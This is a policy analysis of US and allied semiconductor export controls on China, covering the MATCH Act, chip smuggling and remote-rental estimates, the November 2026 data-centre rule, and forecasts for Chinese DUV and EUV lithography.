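Events in November 2026 suggest that China's threat to withhold minerals has limits. On 9 November China extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls, but only to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A week later the United States issued a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. China protested, but on 24 November it still extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States, this time to 27 January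 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Washington could therefore tighten a chip rule during the truce without immediately losing access to Chinese minerals, but the extensions are so short that Beijing can reconsider every few weeks.

US allies are exposed as well. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers soon ran short of parts. The chips were cheap and old-fashioned, but factories could not replace them in time. A government considering joining a new US control has to weigh this kind of loss as well as the sales its own companies would give up.

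### The fight over chipmaking tools

Members of both parties in Congress now want to make allies join the controls. The MATCH Act, which they introduced in April 2026, would forbid sales of certain chipmaking machines, especially immersion DUV, to anyone in China. Existing controls depend more on which fab is buying. The change is meant to address the risk that a Chinese company could order a machine for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The bill would also cut off every plant belonging to five companies: Huawei, the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

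A bill sponsored by Senator Ricketts and others would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they could not show progress by then, the US Commerce Department would have to act alone by extending the foreign direct product rule (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

The limits on servicing may matter as much as the limits on sales. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would gradually disable machines that China already has. Few other controls affect equipment that a buyer has already installed. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators replaced the outright servicing ban with a requirement that ASML get US permission to service restricted tools in China. An earlier amendment had dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves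 to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

The bill gained support in November after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information. The affair had little to do with Dutch lithography machines, so its effect on the bill can make US policy look unpredictable to the Dutch government.

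On 8 December congressional leaders published the text of the annual defence bill, which includes a version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the measure, said this version is weaker than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill would also ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months. The measure was not yet law, but it had a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

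For now, China cannot buy EUV machines, and it needs Dutch or Japanese licences for the better immersion DUV machines. ASML still sells China other DUV machines and services those already there. HBM still needs a US licence under a separate 2024 requirement, and the November rule on renting chips does not cover it.

### Will the controls hold together?

People who expect the allies to drift apart point first to lost sales. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also says Chinese rivals would build their own tools faster, but ASML has so much to lose that it would be likely to say this whether or not it were true.

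Allied governments also object to having controls imposed on them. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chinese state media have an interest in reporting a quarrel among allies, but the Dutch foreign ministry made the same complaint to POLITICO. Since April 2026, Chinese regulations have also allowed the government to take countermeasures against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, so a company that complies with US controls may face countermeasures in China.

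The US government has also weakened its case for joint export controls. In 2026 it licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies while Congress was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling machines that could help China make a substitute. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should lose revenue to protect a lead over China when Nvidia was allowed to sell its chips there.

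The best evidence that the allies will keep cooperating is the block on EUV sales, which has lasted more than seven years, through three US administrations and several Dutch governments. The allies have also added to their controls since 2019. They complained about American pressure before 2023 and then adopted new licensing rules, so complaints in 2026 are weak evidence that they will refuse this time.

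The Dutch block on EUV sales to China has cost fairly little to maintain. No Chinese fab ever had one of the machines, so there was no existing business to lose, and other customers now want more of them than ASML can build. Immersion DUV is different because ASML has Chinese customers, installed machines and service contracts to lose. The EUV record is good evidence that the Netherlands will keep up a control it adopted itself at modest cost, but much weaker evidence that it would put the same effort into a costly one written by Congress.

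Much of the allied criticism is about who decides, so allies might accept a negotiated version. If Washington acts alone, ASML will probably comply because it can't do without its American subsidiary. Detection of violations would be more likely to suffer. US officials depend on Dutch and Japanese authorities to check shipments and investigate middlemen, and a government that considers a rule illegitimate has little reason to spend money on enforcing it.

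These controls target one rival, and the allies have their own military reasons to support them. A worldwide limit on AI training might require the allies to restrict chips for friendly countries too. The closest attempt at that was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government abandoned within four months.

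## How much restricted computing power leaks through existing supply?

Even if the allies keep every control in place, Chinese developers can get restricted computing power without anyone building a new factory. They have had five ways to do this, three of which were legal under US rules at the time.

| Route | Legal under US rules? | Approximate size, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion: someone buys chips legally, then moves them to a buyer or place the rules forbid | No | 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
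| Hidden orders: a company orders chips from a contract chipmaker for a banned customer | No | Up to about 800,000 |
| Remote access: a developer rents chips in another country | Yes, until November 2026 | 1 million by the end of 2026, as projected before the rules changed |
| Weaker chips: a designer makes a chip that falls just below a limit | Yes, until the limit changes | 220,000 from Nvidia's H20, up to April 2025 |
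| Stockpiling: a buyer stocks up before a rule takes effect | Yes | Unknown |

The figures cover different periods and some are much firmer than others, so their sum would mean little.

### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody keeps statistics on smuggling, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that become public. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did this in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, but the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated two kinds of smuggling, one through shell companies that buy small lots and one through cloud companies that buy in bulk and pass some of the chips on. They also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock that sellers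 claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s, though sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is newer, covers the period to the end of 2025, and estimates the same quantity in two ways. The first method starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusts that number down for allegations that may be false and up for smuggling that nobody has noticed, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives 700,000. Together they give the median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the compute in China.

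The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Other estimates are similar, but they support the CNAS estimate less than independent ones would. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 to reach a total of 452,000, and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS method. All three also rely on many of the same news reports.

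Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through Malaysia from elsewhere. Also, not every server contains AI chips.

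### The two cases that dominate the count

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has ruled on either. By contrast, a case against the company Hao Global ended in a plea deal and involved 1,776 H100s.

In the larger case, the Department of Justice accused three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of secretly sending servers with Nvidia chips to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, March 2026). The manufacturer sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary. The indictment specifically traces only $510 million of that, about a fifth, to China, although prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

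The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so might be in China, or they might have been in storage, in transit or with another legal buyer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

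In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. American and Singaporean officials then inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore's police found no offence but warned her and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations are continuing.

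On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors publicly accused Megaspeed of a role in smuggling for the first time. In *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the Department of Justice alleged that a Chinese executive had worked with defendants in the server case to send chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers. If that is true, the two cases may overlap, and adding their totals may count some chips twice. The executive and one of the original defendants are fugitives, and the Super Micro co-founder is awaiting trial.

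The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law (Scribner 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Huang told senators under oath that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened with a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That defence is convenient for a company that profits from every sale, but resellers are the hardest part of the supply chain to monitor.

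The Megaspeed case also suggests that enforcement at a chokepoint depends on a government's willingness to stop sales as well as its ability to detect violations. Commerce was suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to it until mid-2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of restricting exports to Megaspeed too late. President Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China.

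### Hidden customers, weaker chips and early buying

Restricted computing power has leaked even through contract chipmaking, which should be the easiest place to stop evasion. Years after TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, it made a large number of dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips) that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The orders had come from Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC alerted the US government in October 2024.

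Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2025 that government officials had put the number of dies at more than 2 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies and has about four-fifths of the H100's computing power, so 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million chips, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The real number would be lower because some chips fail during packaging. Even so, one deceptive customer may have obtained about as much computing power as all the smugglers together.

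The United States responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Chipmakers must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer ordered it or they have other acceptable evidence that it is not. In November 2026 BIS began accepting fewer kinds of evidence. The rule has a better chance of working than similar rules for resellers because there are so few advanced chipmakers.

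Selling chips designed to fall below a limit is legal, so the size of this route is better documented. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the US licence requirement of April 2025. Those chips had as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s, though this comparison understates how useful the H20 is for running models. Whether these sales count as leakage is debatable, because the policy worked as intended if the US government chose the limit deliberately.

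The United States relied less on a performance limit when it began considering licences for the more powerful H200 in January 2026. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap each product's shipments to China at 50% of its US sales and require an independent laboratory to test every shipment. Chinese buyers must also screen remote users to avoid renting the chips to a banned organisation.

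Stockpiling is the hardest of the five to measure because a hurried purchase looks like any other. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Buyers were trying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to apply from May. Some of the increase may also have come from Malaysia's own data-centre boom, and some from smuggling. The US government gave buyers much less time to prepare in November 2026, when it announced a rule on the 16th and put it into effect on the 19th.

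### Renting chips abroad

Until that November rule, a Chinese company barred from buying a chip could usually rent the same chip in another country, because the chip never entered China and so was not exported there. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

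In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Carrying the data on drives would have meant they did not need a fast internet connection. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025).

By late 2026 Chinese companies were legally renting a large amount of computing power abroad. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to them. Kok and colleagues report her estimate without a range. They also cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. That projection predates the new rule.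 If its 2026 figure is right, legal renting gave Chinese companies more computing power that year than was smuggled in total through 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule controls chips going to data centres abroad, rather than rental contracts as such. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world now needs a US licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

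"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate this for a chip, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

- One H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units
- The threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

In 90 days, at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, about 760 H100s could perform 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is less than 2% of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations specified in the revoked US executive order. The threshold therefore allows modest projects but not the training of a leading model at one site. To make it harder to divide the work among sites, BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to operate as a unit.

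The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

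Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they may "face future export restrictions". This threat is strong for a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but weak for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested.

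Another weakness is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online. The same chips can train a language model, so a data-centre operator has to find out what its customer is running, which is hard if the customer disguises the work.

Kok and colleagues describe how the rule had effects within days. Tencent said it might need longer to develop a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, told investors. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, according to an analyst at Maybank.

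These are early reactions, and Tencent and Alibaba have an interest in blaming Washington for delays. The reaction of the lenders and server makers is more convincing because they were giving up business. It also shows how a rule can work without many inspections. A data centre that might lose its supply of chips is a bad credit risk, so banks have their own reasons to ask who its customers are.

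### Which remedies would help

Location checks based on signal travel times would help most with diversion. They might have shown whether Megaspeed's missing chips were still in South-East Asia. Physical inspections are easier to fool. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto other machines before inspectors arrived. A chip that proves its identity electronically would be harder to fake than a serial number. An owner could still disconnect the chip, but if a thousand chips stopped responding at once, investigators would have a lead.

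Location checks on chips may not require Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. The Senate was still considering chip-tracking proposals in mid-November, but CNAS argues that BIS could already require regular proof of location as a condition of export licences. The November rule makes this more practical, because many buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries now need those licences. The main gaps would be buyers who need no licence and chips sold earlier whose owners refuse to install the necessary software.

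Location checks would do nothing about renting, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is. To address renting, data-centre operators need to know who their customers are and who owns those customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends these customer checks partly because the US government cannot otherwise know how Chinese companies use compute abroad. But ownership can be hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership was opaque and that its ultimate owners might have ties to China.

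More money for enforcement would probably help. CNAS estimated that smugglers had likely made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had an annual budget of $55 million for enforcing export controls. Rewards for whistleblowers could also help, since the people most likely to know about a diverted shipment work for the companies that handle it. Chip smuggling has become a higher priority since CNAS made its estimate. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations.

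### Does leakage defeat a rule?

Too much computing power has leaked for a rule to stop every Chinese developer from training a very large model. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled chips is nearly seven times the 43,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Smugglers sold many of their chips in small lots to different buyers, which makes it harder to assemble a large cluster, but until November 2026 developers could legally get around that problem by renting computing power abroad.

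If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, leakage has weakened the controls without defeating them. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's total but only 3% of the world's. That implies China had about 9% of the world's compute and would have had about 6% without smuggling. Smuggling also raised costs for buyers, who could pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The extra cost did not always reach users, however. CNAS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

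The reaction to the November rule suggests that closing a large legal route can matter more than catching smugglers. Chinese companies had been renting computing power openly and on a large scale, so the United States could restrict them by changing the law. Some may now turn to smuggled chips, which would make part of the gain temporary, but it will take longer to learn how many do.

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise them and the police have no reason to intervene. If China joined an international agreement to limit training and enforced it, that open market would probably shrink. But if the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat, it could start with hundreds of thousands of chips already in the country that no foreign regulator had recorded.

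## How long does it take to build a separate advanced chip industry?

Smuggled and rented chips still come from the few companies that governments can already control, but a country with its own advanced chip industry would not need those companies. The time needed to build one depends mainly on whether the existing suppliers help. A new fab takes roughly two to five years with their help. Without it, the country must also learn to make the machines inside the fab, and only one company has ever made the most advanced kind.

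### Building a fab with the suppliers' help

TSMC announced its first advanced fab in the United States, in Arizona, in May 2020. It expected to spend $12 billion and start production in 2024. Construction began in 2021. TrendForce reported that the project fell a year behind, as did other large American fabs, but TSMC made up most of the delay and was producing 4 nm chips there by the end of 2024. It has since made the project much larger, and in March 2025 it raised its planned spending there to $165 billion.

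TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, took less time to build. The company and its Japanese partners began construction in April 2022, opened the plant in February 2024 and started mass production that December. The fab cost about $8.6 billion, of which the Japanese government agreed to pay more than a third. It was easier to build than the Arizona fab because it makes chips at 12 to 28 nm, several generations behind what AI chips need.

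Rapidus is a harder test because it started from nothing. Eight Japanese companies founded it in August 2022 to make 2 nm chips, which no Japanese company had come close to making. Rapidus licensed the technology from IBM, began building in Hokkaido in September 2023, received an EUV machine from ASML at the end of 2024 and made its first 2 nm test transistors in July 2025. It set a target of 2027 for mass production and estimated the total cost at about ¥5 trillion, more than $30 billion. If it meets that target, it will have taken five years, with licensed technology, machines that already worked and a great deal of public money. It would still have to raise its yield enough to compete with TSMC.

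Data on older fabs suggest that construction itself is fairly quick almost everywhere. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020.

| Place | Average days from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
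| China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| South-East Asia | 781 |
| World | 682 |

The United States has become slower at building fabs, averaging 918 days in the 2010s, compared with 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports similar figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, of about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte says American construction takes longer because permits are slow and builders do not work around the clock. Advanced fabs can take longer than these averages, as in Arizona, but the delay there was a matter of months.

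China can therefore build a fab about as quickly as anyone else, but it cannot equip one with the best machines. A fab in Arizona or Hokkaido depends on the same few makers of lithography machines as one in Taiwan does.

Suppose a Gulf state paid TSMC to build an advanced fab on its territory. The Dutch government could refuse to license the export of the EUV machines. Even if the machines arrived, the fab would need ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep them running. The US foreign direct product rule could also apply to the fab's chips, just as it does to chips made in Taiwan. The Gulf state would gain some authority over the fab, and its chip supply would be safer from a war or earthquake in Taiwan, but it would still be exposed to US and Dutch export controls.

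The fabs that the United States and Japan have paid for also make the supply of chips more secure and give the host governments more direct control over it. But they all depend on the same toolmakers, so they leave the chokepoint in lithography as narrow as before.

### Prototype, working chip, mass production

A country that cannot buy chipmaking machines has to build them, and lithography machines would probably take the longest. News reports about Chinese lithography often conflate three achievements that can be many years apart.

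A prototype shows that some essential part of the machine works, which for EUV may mean only that it produces light of the right wavelength. A working chip shows that the light source, optics, moving stages and light-sensitive coating can work together at least once. For mass production, the machine has to do this thousands of times a day, align each layer precisely with the last, and break down rarely enough for the fab to make money. ASML's current flagship immersion DUV machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

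Small faults matter because a chip goes through so many steps. If a chip needs 40 difficult exposures and each one ruins 1% of the chips, about 67% survive. If each exposure ruins 3%, only about 30% survive. A laboratory can call either result a success, but a fab with a 30% yield has to process more than twice as many wafers for the same output. DUV makes this problem worse because it needs repeated exposures to produce very fine patterns.

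A chipmaking machine's speed matters as much as its accuracy. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Xizhi, a Chinese machine that draws circuits with a beam of electrons. Officials in Hangzhou said it could draw lines 8 nm wide, and Chinese media presented it as an alternative to ASML's lithography machines. But Xizhi draws a circuit bit by bit, whereas ASML's machines project a whole pattern at once. Xizhi is useful for research and for making the masks that carry those patterns, but it is far too slow for mass production.

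ASML's history gives an idea of how long each stage takes. An American-led consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997, and ASML joined it in 1999. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, and in 2008 AMD and IBM announced a working test chip with one EUV layer. ASML shipped a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV commercially in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020. The industry therefore took about two years to get from a demonstration machine to a test chip, and another eleven to get to a commercial product.

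### What ASML's history implies for China

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the most detailed public forecast for China, starts from this history. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, wrote it in June 2026 with The Substrate, which also published it. It forecasts when two kinds of Chinese machine would enter large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. The DUV machines would let China make more AI chips, and the EUV machines would let it make better ones.

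They estimated each date in two ways. First, they added the time the world's industry took to develop the technology to the year China started. Second, they found the old ASML machine most similar to China's latest one and assumed that China would take as long as ASML did to develop the technology from that point.

| Machine | China's starting point | Time it took elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
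| EUV, by industry | 2015, the "Made in China 2025" plan | 23 years, from the 1997 consortium to TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020 | 2038 |
| EUV, by industry | 2021, when serious commercial work began | The same 23 years | 2044 |
| EUV, by machine | 2025 prototype, if it matches ASML's 2008 machines | 12 years, from 2008 to 2020 | 2037 |
| EUV, by machine | 2025 prototype, if it matches ASML's 2006 machines | 14 years, from 2006 to 2020 | 2039 |
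| DUV, by industry | 2002, when the lithography company SMEE began | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018 | 2032 |
| DUV, by industry | 2011, when SMEE made its first DUV machine | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine in 1991 to 2018 | 2038 |
| DUV, by machine | 2025 prototype, equivalent to ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 years, to ASML's 7 nm-capable machine of 2015 | 2033 |
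| DUV, by machine | The same 2025 prototype | 11 years, to TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018 | 2036 |

The forecast uses the midpoint of each pair. That gives 2041 and 2038 for EUV, and 2035 and about 2034 or 2035 for DUV. The AI Futures Project treats these dates as starting points to adjust in light of other evidence, and argues that predicting either machine in the 2020s requires strong justification.

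The method is weak because it relies on a single company, ASML, and one that succeeded. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but never brought a machine to market, so a fair comparison would include some chance that China never does either. In that respect, using ASML alone makes the dates too early.

In another respect it makes them too late. Nobody in 1988 was trying to make 7 nm chips. The industry had to find customers for each generation before starting the next, so the 30 years from the first DUV research machine to 7 nm production include a lot of time spent waiting for demand. A country that starts with a 7 nm target does not have to stop at every generation.

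Comparing machines avoids some of this difficulty, but it requires knowing how good China's machines are, and no outsider has measured one. The AI Futures Project compares the Chinese DUV prototype of 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* compares it with a 2008 model, which would move the estimates from 2033 and 2036 to 2032 and 2035. An error of a year or two in placing the prototype therefore matters much less than the assumption that China will move at ASML's speed. If China moves twice as fast, the EUV estimates fall to 2031 and 2032. To get EUV into mass production by 2029, China would have to do in four years what took ASML and its customers at least twelve.

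### Beijing's target and other forecasts

The Chinese government's own target looks far more ambitious than this forecast. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips by 2028, but the sources themselves thought 2030 was more realistic.

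Beijing's target date is for a working chip and the AI Futures Project's forecast is for large-scale commercial production, so both could turn out to be right. Twelve years passed between the American test chip of 2008 and TSMC's 5 nm production. If China made its first EUV chip in 2028 and then took as long, it would reach mass production in 2040. If it took half as long, it would get there in 2034.

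Other forecasts also disagree less than they seem to. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. That is close to the AI Futures Project's range, though he has a stake in how hard people think ASML's machines are to copy. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. The AI Futures Project points out that ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's EUV prediction could come true with China still many years from commercial machines. His DUV prediction conflicts with the AI Futures Project's forecast only if he meant machines that can make 7 nm chips in large numbers.

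Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that a Chinese breakthrough could take five, ten or fifteen years. He doubted the resulting machines would compete with ASML's but thought they would be "good enough for China".

Chinese insiders have not been especially optimistic either. In early 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the leaders of several other Chinese chip companies called the country's toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They suggested that by 2030 China should aim for stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line using only domestic equipment. The AI Futures Project takes this to imply large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, which is within its forecast range. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged that China still relied on DUV while its researchers worked on EUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks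 EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

In March 2025 Chinese media reported a faster timeline, with Huawei beginning trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. Nobody confirmed the report, and the prototype that Reuters described nine months later had not made a chip. According to CSIS, such stories are common because local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention and money, and claiming a breakthrough helps them get both. But secrecy can also hide real progress. The Shenzhen prototype had existed for most of a year before Reuters reported on it.

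### The DUV machines of 2026

In July 2026, a month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion DUV machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known firm that had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered the first five. ASML's shares fell 8% on the day the story broke.

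The forecast was about machines that make 7 nm chips on a large scale, and it had already taken into account a report that Yuliangsheng hoped for mass production as early as 2027. Some observers still saw the new machines as a quick refutation, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted them with a forecast that was "barely a month old". The first five machines went to fabs for testing. They can print the features of a 28 nm chip in one exposure, and could reportedly reach 7 nm with repeated exposures, as SMIC already does on ASML's machines. Analysts at JP Morgan said that what matters in a fab is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs", and Aishengna has published no figures for any of these.

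The news does strengthen the case for the earlier end of the DUV range. State planners had merged rival teams, and a company was building more than one machine at a time. The company had also found fabs willing to test them, which Chinese lithography companies had struggled to find. SMEE has had a 90 nm machine since 2011 but has sold almost none for making chips. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that academics had approved the country's lithography machines but no chipmaker dared to use one. An executive quoted by Nikkei Asia had seen an SMEE machine that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's fab.

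Quantity would remain a problem even if the new machines worked well. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need nine years to make as many.

The machines also aren't fully Chinese. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts come from Japan, and that their late delivery limited production in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how the lenses got there. If they came from old ASML machines or middlemen, those sources could supply a few prototypes but hardly 20 machines a year.

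In November 2026 SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its latest machines came from China and that volume production was beginning, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But if the rest includes the lens, a foreign government can still stop production. A better sign of independence would be a Chinese fab that runs many Chinese machines every day and reports acceptable yields.

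### What could shorten the wait

China's greatest advantage is that it knows EUV is possible. ASML spent years testing ideas that failed, including a xenon light source, which it later replaced with tin. Decades of published research now describe the approach that worked, so China can avoid some of the risk and many of the dead ends. It must still learn how to meet the known requirements, such as how to polish a mirror until it is almost perfectly smooth.

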